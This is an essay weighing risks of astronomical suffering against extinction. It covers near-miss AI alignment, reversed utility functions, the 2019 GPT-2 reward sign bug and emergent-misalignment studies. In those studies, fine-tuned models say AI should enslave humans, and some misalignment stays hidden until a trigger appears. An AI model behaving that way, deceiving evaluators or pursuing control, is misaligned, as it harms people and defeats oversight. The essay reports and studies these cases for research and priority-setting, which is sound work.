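| An AI system with a 0.2% chance of a terrible future | 0.91 | −0.61 |
| An AI system with a 2% chance of a terrible future | 1.09 | 2.99 |

If s is 200, extinction is better than survival when nothing follows it, but worse when it would probably lead to something more dangerous than humanity. The same values can therefore favor either extinction or survival, depending on what causes the extinction. If the AI system created many minds with good lives, z could instead be close to 1.

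### Evidence from history

The treatment of animals is the clearest evidence that technology can increase suffering even as human lives improve. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, humans have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, with the number rising to about 70 billion by 2020. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, mostly in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. Mogensen notes that this may be a bad sign for digital minds if we come to view them mainly as tools.

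But farmers had to use animals that could already suffer, whereas engineers might be able to design digital workers that can't. Meat grown from cells could also make factory farming uneconomic. And if most wild animals have lives that are worse than not existing, the decline in their numbers may have offset the suffering on farms.

The evidence from human history is also mixed. People have abolished slavery in many places, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz see a long decline in violence. They also cite surveys in which most people report being happy, though people may call a life worth living even when it contains more suffering than happiness. Most of the suffering humans now cause seems to result from indifference, not hatred. This suggests that incidental suffering is more likely than deliberate cruelty, but gives little indication of how often it would outweigh everything good in a future.

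All this evidence comes from a single species with about 200 years of industrial history. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that we are using it to predict perhaps 500 million more years on Earth, and far longer elsewhere. Suppose someone thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and that the history of factory farming is twice as probable if q is 10%. Taking that history into account raises her average estimate from about 5% to 6.7%, which lowers the break-even ratio from about 19 to 14. Someone who started 99% confident in 0.1% would move only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 20, even though they interpret the evidence in the same way.

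## AI systems that are nearly but not fully aligned

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals people intend it to have. One reason to do this is to stop a powerful system from causing human extinction. But in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that alignment work could make astronomical suffering more likely if it almost succeeds.

The standard example of a badly misaligned system is one that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would have little reason to create minds, except perhaps as workers or for research. A system that had learned most human values would have a strong reason to create minds, because people value happy lives. It might fill many galaxies with them, and if it had misunderstood what makes a life good, it would repeat the mistake in every galaxy.

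Tomasik uses "near miss" to mean an attempt at alignment that almost succeeds, but whose remaining error makes the result worse than failing outright. In ordinary speech, the term means an accident that was narrowly avoided.

### A reversed goal and unhappy minds

In SignFlip, one of Tomasik's two examples, an AI system has a utility function V that scores every possible outcome and perfectly describes human values. The system is instructed to maximise V, but a cosmic ray or a programmer's slip puts a minus sign in front of the function. The system now maximises −V and seeks the outcome that people would consider worst, so a more accurate description of human values leads to a worse result.

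Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would guard against cosmic rays, and independent teams could check each other's work for sign errors. But people do make such mistakes. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign was asked about a suspicious email and replied that it was "legitimate". He had meant to type "illegitimate", and the hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

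In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask the system to create as many happy minds as possible, but its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it builds suffer from something like severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik thinks this is perhaps a little more realistic than SignFlip. It would also contain far less suffering for its size, because the suffering is a by-product rather than the system's goal.

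The safest values to give an AI system depend on which error is more likely. A system that cared only about preventing suffering would not fill space with minds, so it could not produce MisconfiguredMinds. But it would offer no protection against SignFlip, because reversing its goal would make it pursue the worst outcome for a negative utilitarian, which is also the worst for a classical utilitarian. Tomasik notes that a goal that counted only happiness would be the least dangerous to reverse, since a system that minimised happiness would have no reason to create misery.

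Persuading people to care about animals could also backfire. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer that could simulate one human might be able to simulate 28 cows. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than 1/28 of a human. By their own standards, a MisconfiguredMinds future full of cows would be worse than one full of people, and persuading others to care about cows might make that future more likely.

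### One in a million

Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show how a small chance of reversal could outweigh the benefits of opposing suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain only a millionth (10⁻⁶) of the suffering that it would be possible to create. A system that opposed suffering could then prevent at most that millionth. If its goal were reversed, it would create all the suffering it could. So if the chance of reversal is p, the comparison is roughly between

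10⁻⁶ prevented and p created,

both as fractions of the maximum. On these numbers, giving the system a concern for suffering does more harm than good if p is above one in a million.

The calculation is very different for someone who wants to create something rare by default, such as paperclips. If a system that maximised paperclips began to minimise them, the universe would lose only the few it would otherwise have had, while successful maximisation would add a great many.

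The figure of a millionth is a guess, and the critical chance of reversal changes in proportion to it. If the future would by default contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, the critical chance would be one in a thousand. The calculation also attributes all the harm of a reversal to the concern for suffering. But a system that had learned ordinary human values would already have learned that people dread torture, so reversing its goal might be almost as bad even if nobody had worked to make it give more weight to suffering.

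Tomasik does not claim to know whether such concern is harmful overall. He suspects it is quite positive among people who might study these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI system's goals.

### The curve of near-miss risk

Without alignment work, the chance of a near miss is close to zero because nobody has pointed the system towards human values. Perfect alignment rules out a near miss, so the risk must peak somewhere in between. Tomasik compares this with the Laffer curve, on which tax rates of 0% and 100% both raise no revenue. Nobody knows which side of the peak we are on, so a little more alignment work could raise or lower the risk of a near miss.

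A simple model shows how the curve might arise. Suppose human values have ten parts and a system has the same independent chance of learning each part correctly. The system is aligned if it learns all ten and nearly aligned if it learns exactly nine.

| Chance of learning each part | All ten correct | Exactly nine correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 70% | 3% | 12% |
| 90% | 35% | 39% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

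Suppose also that one in a hundred of the systems with nine correct parts brings about astronomical suffering, and that every other failure is worth the same as extinction. Improving from 70% to 90% then raises the chance of success by 32 percentage points and the chance of astronomical suffering by about 0.27 points. That improvement is worth making only if s, the badness of the terrible future relative to the goodness of the good one, is below about 120. Improving from 90% to 99% is worth doing whatever s is, because it makes success more likely and astronomical suffering less likely.

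The curve covers only near misses, and Tomasik doubts that they are clearly worse overall than other outcomes. The system in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate people in agony if that were useful. A near-miss system might also misunderstand consciousness and create far less of it than a fully aligned system would, and so perhaps less suffering. But outcomes like SignFlip could be bad enough to dominate the comparison even if they are very unlikely. Tomasik says he has no firm opinion.

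### A case with numbers

Suppose that a programme of alignment work moves 10 percentage points of probability from extinction to a good future, and 0.1 points from extinction to astronomical suffering. With extinction at 0 and the good future at 1, the programme is worth

0.10 × 1 − 0.001 × s.

This is positive only if s is below 100. Models like Jones's, in which AI either makes people richer or kills them, would include the 10 points but not the 0.1.

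Suppose, as in some earlier examples, that the good future consists of lives at +10 and the terrible future consists of equally many lives at −100. For the views with a ceiling, suppose also that both futures contain very many lives.

| View | s | Is the programme worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling and floor, with bads mirroring goods | Close to 1 | Yes |
| Total view | 10 | Yes |
| Average view, negligible background | 10 | Yes |
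| Critical level of 2 | 12.75 | Yes |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, w = 5 | 50 | Yes |
| Critical level of 9 | 109 | No |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, w = 20 | 200 | No |
| Ceiling and no floor | Extremely large | No |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | No finite value | No |
| Absolute priority for tortured lives | No finite value | No |

On Thomas's version of the procreation asymmetry, the programme would be permissible but not required, because the future lives it makes more likely are good in expectation. If the terrible lives were more than ten times worse, the programme would be wrong. Both verdicts leave out people now alive, who have their own reasons to want the programme, since it reduces their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 10 percentage points.

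If the terrible future lasted eleven times as long as the good one, as in the earlier lock-in example, s would be 110, which would change the total view's verdict.

Risk aversion lowers the threshold, and lowers it more when a good future is unlikely to begin with. For example, if the risk function is r(p) = p² and there was no chance of astronomical suffering before the programme, a programme that raises the chance of a good future from 50% to 60% is worth doing only if s is below about 55. If it raises the chance from 10% to 20%, the threshold is about 15.

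The case also assumes that a misaligned system would leave nothing of value or disvalue behind. If its future had value z, like that of the AI successors in the previous section, the programme would be worth doing when

s < 100 − 101z.

If z is −1, the threshold rises to 201. Even strict negative utilitarians could then support the programme. If the good future contained no suffering, the programme would reduce expected suffering as long as the misaligned system would cause more than 1/101 as much suffering as the terrible future. Tomasik's doubt about paperclip maximisers therefore matters a great deal to people most worried about near misses.

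### Staying away from the worst goals

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) proposed a way to reduce the 0.1 points directly. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of an AI outcome worse than one in which a system quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. He argues that an advanced system's design should be far from any design that could lead to one of these worse outcomes. A system that maximises V fails this test, because changing a single sign would make it maximise −V. It also invites extortion, since V identifies the outcome that would make the most effective threat.

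Yudkowsky thinks we can keep an AI system's goals well away from those that would lead to outcomes worse than extinction, because most simple goals would lead a system to kill us and very few would lead it to keep us alive in torment. We can't do the same for extinction. Any system powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that can work out 17 + 17 = 34 is close to one that gives −34. The best we can do there is try to prevent the errors.

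Designers could add a decoy to the system's goal to limit the harm if the goal were reversed, but Yudkowsky explains why one such decoy would not work. The designers would tell the system that the worst thing in the universe, far worse than any torture, is a piece of paper bearing a certain meaningless string of characters. If the goal were reversed, the system would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than paperclips. But the system would realise that nobody would ever write the string if its own goal didn't mention it, so the easiest way to prevent the paper from appearing would be to leave the decoy out of the goals of any successor it built. Designers might instead choose a harmless event that would occasionally happen anyway, and give it just enough weight for the system to spend a little effort preventing it.

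Yudkowsky prefers that AI systems, at least early ones, not contain a complete description of human values. They would instead carry out limited tasks and avoid every large side effect that their operators had not approved. This would let them avoid disasters without containing a list of the worst ones. If a system learned from examples, the people labelling them could put death and fates worse than death in one category, "bad". Reversing the system's goal would then not make it aim specifically for anything worse than death.

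This would protect against MisconfiguredMinds too, because nobody would have asked the system to fill the universe with minds. But the system would not create the good future either. People would have to do that later, with a better-understood system or by other means. Using one label for death and worse is also a problem, because a system that could not prevent both would have no reason to prefer extinction to endless misery.

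Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they can already describe what people fear most. But a system can have this information without having a goal that refers to it. Yudkowsky's principle applies mainly to goals, which are where a reversal would cause harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts research into AI designs that reduce near-miss risks among the most robust ways to prevent astronomical suffering.

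### The reversed reward of 2019

Two years after Yudkowsky wrote about reversed goals, OpenAI accidentally reversed one while training GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that researchers were training the model to continue text in a particular style, such as a positive tone. People compared samples of its output, and researchers rewarded the model for text like the samples they preferred.

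A code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for departing from the original model's output, so the text was fluent but negative in tone. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI suggested letting anyone rating the output halt the training, much as a cord in Toyota's factories lets any worker stop the production line.

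The incident shows that a sign error can get past a capable team and produce a system that is good at doing the opposite of what they wanted. It also supports Yudkowsky's advice about labels, since the model found the worst output so quickly only because people had marked it as the worst. However, the harm was limited to a batch of offensive text from a program that could only write. The model did nothing to hide the error and was easy to stop.

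Participants in a forum discussion of the incident, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, disagreed about how much it should worry us. One thought there was less than a one-in-a-million chance that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. He expected that in most such cases the system would fail to learn. He took the danger more seriously for a system that already understood the world and then received a goal as a piece of code, but he doubted that developers would build AI that way. Another participant's estimate fell from about one in 3,000 to one in 30,000 during the discussion.

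Suppose that alignment work again adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a good future. If it also creates a one in 30,000 chance of a reversed goal, the work is worth doing unless s is above 3,000. At one in a million, s would have to be above 100,000. On the total view, s could be that high only if the reversed future were far larger than the good one, lasted far longer, or contained suffering thousands of times as intense as the happiness. On views that give suffering more weight, s can reach such values more easily. But the probability estimates are personal guesses, and they fall on both sides of the one in a million in Tomasik's calculation, so they can't answer his question.

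### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Since 2025, researchers have found another way in which a small fault in training can have wide effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, or training it further, on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%.

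The effect seems to depend on what the bad examples imply. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. They also trained models on number sequences written by an AI system that had been instructed to be evil, many of which contained numbers such as 666. These models also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training data.

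This is a little like SignFlip, because many bad behaviours appeared together although nobody had listed them. One explanation is that training on one kind of bad behaviour strengthens a model's shared internal representation of a bad character. Qureshi, introducing an interview with one of the researchers, Owain Evans, describes this representation as a dial that controls how evil a model is. *Re-Emergent Misalignment (2025)* proposes instead that the narrow training wears away the model's earlier alignment. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had never received alignment training, although they had to put their questions to it as part of a programming task.

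The link between different kinds of bad behaviour could also be good news. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that training a model to behave well in one respect might improve it in many others. It considers this only a minor comfort, because the model's concept of goodness may differ from actual goodness, perhaps by giving too much weight to social approval. A superintelligent system that single-mindedly pursued such a concept would probably not produce a good world, which is close to Tomasik's worry about MisconfiguredMinds. The page adds that having a concept of goodness does not make a system act on it reliably.

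These findings provide very little evidence about how likely astronomical suffering is. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, whereas SignFlip requires a system that pursues one goal with great skill. They measured written answers, which another AI model graded, and they warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. None of the experiments involved a system that controlled its future or could create minds. The 20% figure is the share of selected questions to which a model gave misaligned answers, not its chance of causing a terrible future, so it can't be used for q.

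A single percentage can mislead even as a measure of present models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on thirteen datasets and recorded eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models that misbehaved at almost the same overall rate could do so in very different ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

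Developers can weaken the effect. Betley and colleagues cite research in which at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared, and in which a small amount of further training on harmless examples reduced it. But Domingues and colleagues report that current methods do not remove it completely, and that some merely hide it, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it. This result is more worrying for near misses, because a system that passed every test might be in wide use before anyone discovered the fault, whereas the fault in OpenAI's 2019 model was obvious to anyone who read its output.

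### Superintelligence as cause or cure

Tomasik's curve concerns what happens as alignment improves. More broadly, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, could either cause astronomical suffering or prevent it.

A superintelligence that cared about suffering could prevent astronomical suffering by becoming powerful enough to overrule everyone else. Sotala and Gloor discuss Bostrom's concern about an economy of copied minds like the one Hanson described. If anxious or unhappy copies turned out to be more productive, companies that used them would drive out those that didn't. The superintelligence could forbid this, just as it could stop people from using advanced technology to torture others. Without it, competition might continue to produce suffering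 that almost everybody opposed.

But Sotala and Gloor also argue that an indifferent superintelligence could cause a great deal of suffering. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A system that needed many robots or programs to work for it might build them to feel pain, but it would have less reason to build them to feel joy. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. Workers under central control might need little beyond the specific responses. The result could be a vast population that suffered and was hardly ever happy.

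If so, z would be negative, and the case for alignment would be stronger than in the simple version of the example. How strong it is depends on an unsolved question about consciousness. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent system would probably create enormous numbers of suffering programs. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a certain kind of self-model, the system might create few or none.

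Sotala and Gloor also describe near misses, using Bostrom's term "flawed realization". A system that learned its values from human history might give too much weight to ideas that people later abandoned. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they worried more about the improper dreams it might cause than about the pain. A system that absorbed such priorities could share most of our values and still allow terrible suffering for the sake of something we no longer care about.

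Even so, Sotala and Gloor expect general alignment work to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering, because most people don't want such suffering. This assumes that the work prevents more suffering from indifferent systems and from competition than it adds through near misses. They give no probabilities. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Sotala said that some people at the Foundational Research Institute, where he worked, thought extreme suffering might be even more likely than extinction, but he added that this depended on many assumptions.

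They also recommend less ambitious goals. Creating the best possible future may require getting many details right, while a goal that merely avoids a terrible one should be much easier to specify. Developers could give a system a simple fallback goal, which would take over if its main goal failed certain safety tests. In the numerical case, a fallback that turned half of the terrible outcomes into extinction would raise the threshold for s from 100 to 200. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the fallback would have to take over at the right time. The fallback goal should also not simply be to reduce suffering, because if there were several superintelligences, the others could threaten to create suffering to control the system that had adopted it.

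### Faithful alignment with flawed values

A system could also cause astronomical suffering without any technical error. One of Sotala and Gloor's examples is a superintelligence that applies the total view literally. They cite Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space. If it took an extra day to design robots that could work without suffering, about 9 × 10¹⁸ potential lives would be lost. The system would therefore create a billion billion suffering robots rather than wait, assuming that the badness of each robot's life was no greater than the goodness of a human life. Someone who holds the total view might accept this decision as correct. On most suffering-focused views, it would be a catastrophe, even though the system had done what its designers asked.

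The more common worry is about the values most people already have. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) distinguish AI that is aligned with flawed values from AI that is misused or misaligned. They argue that present-day societies give too little priority to preventing suffering, and that faithfully aligned AI could amplify this failure and make it permanent. Such AI might, for example, expand factory farming and the other kinds of incidental suffering described in the previous section. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* also warns that AI could amplify harmful institutions, but adds that AI could also do much to reduce suffering.

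Sotala and Gloor mention two forms that near-alignment could take. If people taught a system to care only about humans, it might be indifferent to the suffering of every other kind of mind. Or its creators might give each person alive a planet or a galaxy to rule, with no restrictions on what happens there. With billions of rulers, some would almost certainly use their territory for cruelty.

If this argument is right, perfect alignment would not eliminate the risk of astronomical suffering, even though it eliminates the risk of a near miss on Tomasik's curve. If one in a hundred of the successfully aligned futures in the numerical case were terrible because of flawed values, the programme would add 9.9 percentage points to the chance of a good future and 0.2 points to the chance of a terrible one. It would then be worth doing only if s were below about 50. Better alignment techniques could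 remove the 0.1 points that come from near misses, but not the 0.1 that come from flawed values.

How serious a partial misalignment is depends on whether the AI system's values can still change. People's moral views have shifted greatly over the past two centuries, and a system that continued to follow its users' wishes would shift with them. The danger that jonleighton and david-veldran emphasise comes from systems outside human control, which would keep applying the values of the time when people built them. Many people also hold conflicting values. For example, they oppose cruelty to animals but buy meat from factory farms, so a system that learned from what they do would draw a different conclusion from one that learned from what they say they believe.

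## What each view implies for priorities among risks

Work on AI alignment can change the chances of extinction, astronomical suffering and a good future at once. Other work, such as preparing for pandemics, mainly affects one of them. To compare such projects, we can estimate the value of moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another.

In the illustrative case, moving one point from extinction to survival gains

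0.01 × (1 − q − qs),

because survivors would still face the chance q of a terrible future. Moving one point from astronomical suffering to a good future gains

0.01 × (1 + s),

because it avoids a loss of s and adds a gain of 1. In the table, q is 1%. The last column shows how many times as much probability the work on extinction would have to move to do as much good as the work on suffering.

| s | One point from extinction to survival | One point from astronomical suffering to a good future | Probability that work on extinction must move, relative to work on suffering |
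|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0098 | 0.02 | About 2 times |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 0.11 | About 12 times |
| 50 | 0.0049 | 0.51 | About 104 times |
| 100 | −0.0001 | 1.01 | No amount is enough |

Reducing the risk of astronomical suffering by one percentage point is worth more than reducing extinction risk by the same amount, whatever the value of s. But the same effort may reduce one risk by far more than the other. Suppose a million dollars could reduce either extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points or the risk of astronomical suffering by 0.001 percentage points. Preventing extinction would then be the better use of the money if s is below about 32.

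The size of each risk also limits what anyone can gain by reducing it. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and q is 1%, the chance of a terrible future is only 0.8 percentage points, so nobody could remove a whole point. If s is below 19, eliminating the 20 points of extinction risk would gain more than eliminating those 0.8 points. The threshold is also 19 if a given effort removes the same fraction of either risk.

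These figures assume that q is the same in the worlds we save as in the others. MacAskill, crediting Philip Trammell, points out that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable. If q were 5% in such worlds and s were 10, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival would be worth 0.0045, about half the figure in the table.

### What effort can change

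Nobody has measured how much a million dollars would reduce the probability of extinction or of astronomical suffering, so the debate is about which risk is likely to be easier to reduce. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that few people work on suffering risks, so the best opportunities may still be available. It adds that work done for other reasons may already make astronomical suffering less likely. For example, many people try to reduce political polarization because they want better government.

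The same guide suggests that a utopia needs many things to go right, while a vast increase in suffering may depend on a fairly simple condition that we could prevent. Making extinction from misaligned AI very unlikely may require new ways of building AI, but broad influence over a system's preferences may be enough to avoid the worst suffering. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that there are many independent routes to astronomical suffering, because blocking one of them would then leave most of the risk in place.

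The more basic difficulty is knowing whether an action makes suffering more or less likely centuries from now. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests looking for states of the world that would last very long once they began, such as a permanent regime. We would then have to predict only what leads to such a state, not everything that happens afterwards. But we would still need to know which of these states are more prone to suffering. The guide concludes that it is unclear whether suffering risks are easier to reduce than other long-term risks.

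### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially follow a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He wrote that for risk-neutral utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The rule treats all existential catastrophes alike. In the illustrative case, only the good future is an OK outcome, so moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future counts as much as moving one from astronomical suffering to the good future, although the second move is 1 + s times as valuable. Moving probability from astronomical suffering to extinction counts for nothing, since both are catastrophes. Moving one point from extinction to survival always raises the chance of an OK outcome by 0.99 points,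 even when s is 100 and the move does slightly more harm than good.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticises the rule from a more optimistic starting point. It imagines that governments could form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using biological weapons that could kill everyone. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make all of future civilization 5% less valuable. Under Bostrom's rule, they should form it. To see what this would cost, let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. An action that changes them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ adds

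(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first part is the value of changing the risk, and the second is the value of changing survivors' future. If K₀ is 1, the world government gains 0.01 and loses 0.05.

A small rise in q could cancel the benefit of reducing extinction risk. With s at 10 and q at 1%, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 0.0089. If a world government achieved this but raised q by 0.08 percentage points, the net gain would be about zero.

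Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall sharply into very good and very bad ones. If every surviving civilization that was good enough eventually became nearly ideal, we would only have to make ours good enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up space, with some using their share well and others badly, so the future could have almost any value between the extremes. The possibility of astronomical suffering raises a further problem, because it means that the bad futures differ greatly from one another.

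The argument that everything except extinction fades with time could still support a focus on survival. But it supports preventing the end of a civilization of human origin, not every existential catastrophe, because a misaligned AI system that killed everyone might continue that civilization. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, values or institutions are also at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. A dictator who held power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and by then might have AI capable of enforcing the regime indefinitely.

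In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) therefore recommend looking beyond existential risk to a broader set of "grand challenges". *Beyond Existential Risk* defines these as events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If s is 10, a change in q of less than 0.01 percentage points would meet this threshold.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's *Better Futures* divides the task of improving the future into two parts. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and "flourishing" is the expected value of the future if it does. Multiplying the two gives the future's overall expected value.

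Suppose the chance of surviving is 80% and flourishing is 10%, meaning that the expected value of the future if we survive is a tenth of the best feasible future's value. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. Guaranteeing the best future if we survive would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising flourishing by one percentage point would add eight times as much value as raising the chance of surviving by one point. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

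The ratio of 36 is very sensitive to the starting figures. If surviving were 95% and flourishing 5%, it would be 361, and at 99% and 1% it would be 9,801. MacAskill also expects flourishing to be more neglected, because most people already want to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them and their families. But he thinks the strongest objection is doubt about tractability, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important.

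This adds another option to the illustrative case. If the good future in that case is a tenth as good as the best feasible one, moving a percentage point of probability from the good future to the best one gains 0.09 on the scale used so far. Moving a point from astronomical suffering to the good future gains more only if s is above 8. If s is 1 and the same effort moves the same amount of probability in each case, improving good futures comes first, preventing terrible ones second and preventing extinction third.

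In an essay with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill also suggests thinking of a future's value as a product of many factors. Three factors of 0.5 give 0.125, so a civilization can do fairly well in every respect and still lose most of the possible value. But if every factor lies between 0 and 1, the product can't be negative. A society that treated digital minds terribly might score 0 on that factor, so its future would count as no worse than extinction, even though it could be far worse if the digital minds greatly outnumbered everyone else and lived in agony.

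The simpler division into surviving and flourishing can include such futures if flourishing can be negative. With q at 1% and s at 100, flourishing is −0.01, and raising the chance of survival lowers expected value. MacAskill recognises that suffering risks affect flourishing and says they might be the top priority on some values, but his series focuses on making good futures better. Under moral uncertainty, he thinks bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times the weight of goods, and he expects such bads to be less common than missed opportunities for good. For those reasons, and because suffering risks are hard to reduce, he suspects that improving good futures is generally the higher priority, but he is far from certain.

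### Downside-focused priorities

Lukas Gloor reaches the opposite ranking for people who give suffering more weight. He calls a moral view downside-focused if, given the facts, people who hold it should mainly work on making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if they should mainly work towards very good futures. Which kind a view is depends on expectations as well as values, so even a classical utilitarian could be downside-focused if pessimistic enough. Gloor's rough guess is that a view becomes downside-focused if it gives extreme suffering about 100 times, or perhaps 1,000 times, the weight of the best happiness.

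His main argument compares two possible futures, each with a 10% chance. In one, life on Earth continues indefinitely much as it is now. In the other, a civilization spreads through space and fills it with misery. Suppose the first contains one unit of suffering and the second contains a million. Turning the first into a paradise would reduce expected suffering by 0.1 units, while lowering the chance of the second by one percentage point would reduce it by 10,000. So someone who wants to reduce suffering should try to prevent the worst futures before trying to perfect ordinary ones.

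The term "downside-focused" covers people who disagree about extinction. At an s of 50, preventing astronomical suffering is worth far more per point than preventing extinction, but survival still has a value of 0.49. At an s of 200, survival has a value of −1.01. People who hold these two values of s could work together on preventing terrible futures but would disagree about whether preventing extinction does good.

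Gloor thinks that preventing nuclear war or pandemics is an unpromising way to reduce suffering. He estimates a roughly 80–93% chance that survivors would rebuild and such a catastrophe would only delay the settlement of space. Since it could instead stop settlement altogether, preventing it would make settlement somewhat more likely. But prevention would also avoid the risk of a rebuilt civilization with worse values or politics, and Gloor suspects, without much confidence, that a rebuilt civilization would turn out worse.

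That suspicion matters a great deal to a strict negative utilitarian. Suppose the chance of recovery is 85% and q is 1% for our civilization. Preventing the catastrophe then reduces expected suffering if q would be above about 1.18% for the rebuilt civilization, since 85% of 1.18% is about 1%. Nobody can estimate q that precisely, so we can't tell whether preventing such catastrophes would increase or reduce suffering.

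Misaligned AI, unlike a pandemic, could fill space with suffering minds, so Gloor thinks alignment work is probably good on downside-focused views too, despite the risk of near misses. He is more confident about AI policy work that reduces dangerous races between developers.

### Why not raise the risk of extinction?

Suffering-focused writers commonly reject deliberately making extinction more likely, even if survival has negative expected value. They cite moral uncertainty, cooperation with people who hold other values, and the side effects of trying.

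Moral uncertainty is the weakest of these reasons. Suppose someone is equally confident in two views, one with s at 10 and the other with s at 200, and measures both on a scale where the good future is worth 1. The average s is 105, just above the break-even ratio of 99, so she should still prefer extinction. She should favour survival only if her confidence in the second view is below about 47%. But both views support preventing astronomical suffering, with gains of 0.11 and 2.01 per percentage point, so she has good reason to work on that instead.

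Keeping humanity alive would also let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. But this helps only if good agents control the future. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that settlements far apart in space might be unable to coordinate, and that AI systems might have taken control from humans by then.

Cooperation gives a stronger reason. Suppose two groups each spend $10 million on lobbying, one against space exploration and the other for it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their money. If they had instead agreed to spend the $20 million on preventing war between AI systems, both could have gained. An attempt to cause extinction would destroy any chance of such agreements, since almost everyone else has a great deal to lose from extinction.

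This argument seems to apply less to someone who could act in secret and had nothing to gain from other people's goodwill. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one reply from decision theory. Agents who reason in similar ways tend to make similar choices, so someone who cooperates has reason to expect that others like her will too. Gloor gives a reason that doesn't depend on what others do in return. He thinks morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as concern for suffering, and most people want humanity to continue. People alive today could also reasonably reject any principle that let others endanger their lives because of a calculation about the far future.

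The side effects can be decisive even for someone who rejects all of this. At an s of 200, one more point of extinction risk is worth about 0.01, which a rise in q of only 0.005 points would cancel. A failed attempt to cause extinction could produce such a rise by leaving the survivors in a worse world, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh warned. The attempt would also discredit everyone who works on reducing suffering.

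In practice, these reasons together are enough to reject raising the risk of extinction. Respect for people now alive is the most secure, because it doesn't depend on estimates of q. But none of these reasons shows that suffering-focused people should make preventing extinction their own priority.

### Measures that several views support

Preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems is a good candidate for shared work. Such a conflict could kill everyone, ruin a good future or lead one side to carry out a threat to create suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this work even more neglected than alignment. Two systems may, for example, fail to agree because each insists on a different but reasonable idea of a fair bargain. Researchers therefore look for bargaining methods that both systems would have an incentive to adopt.

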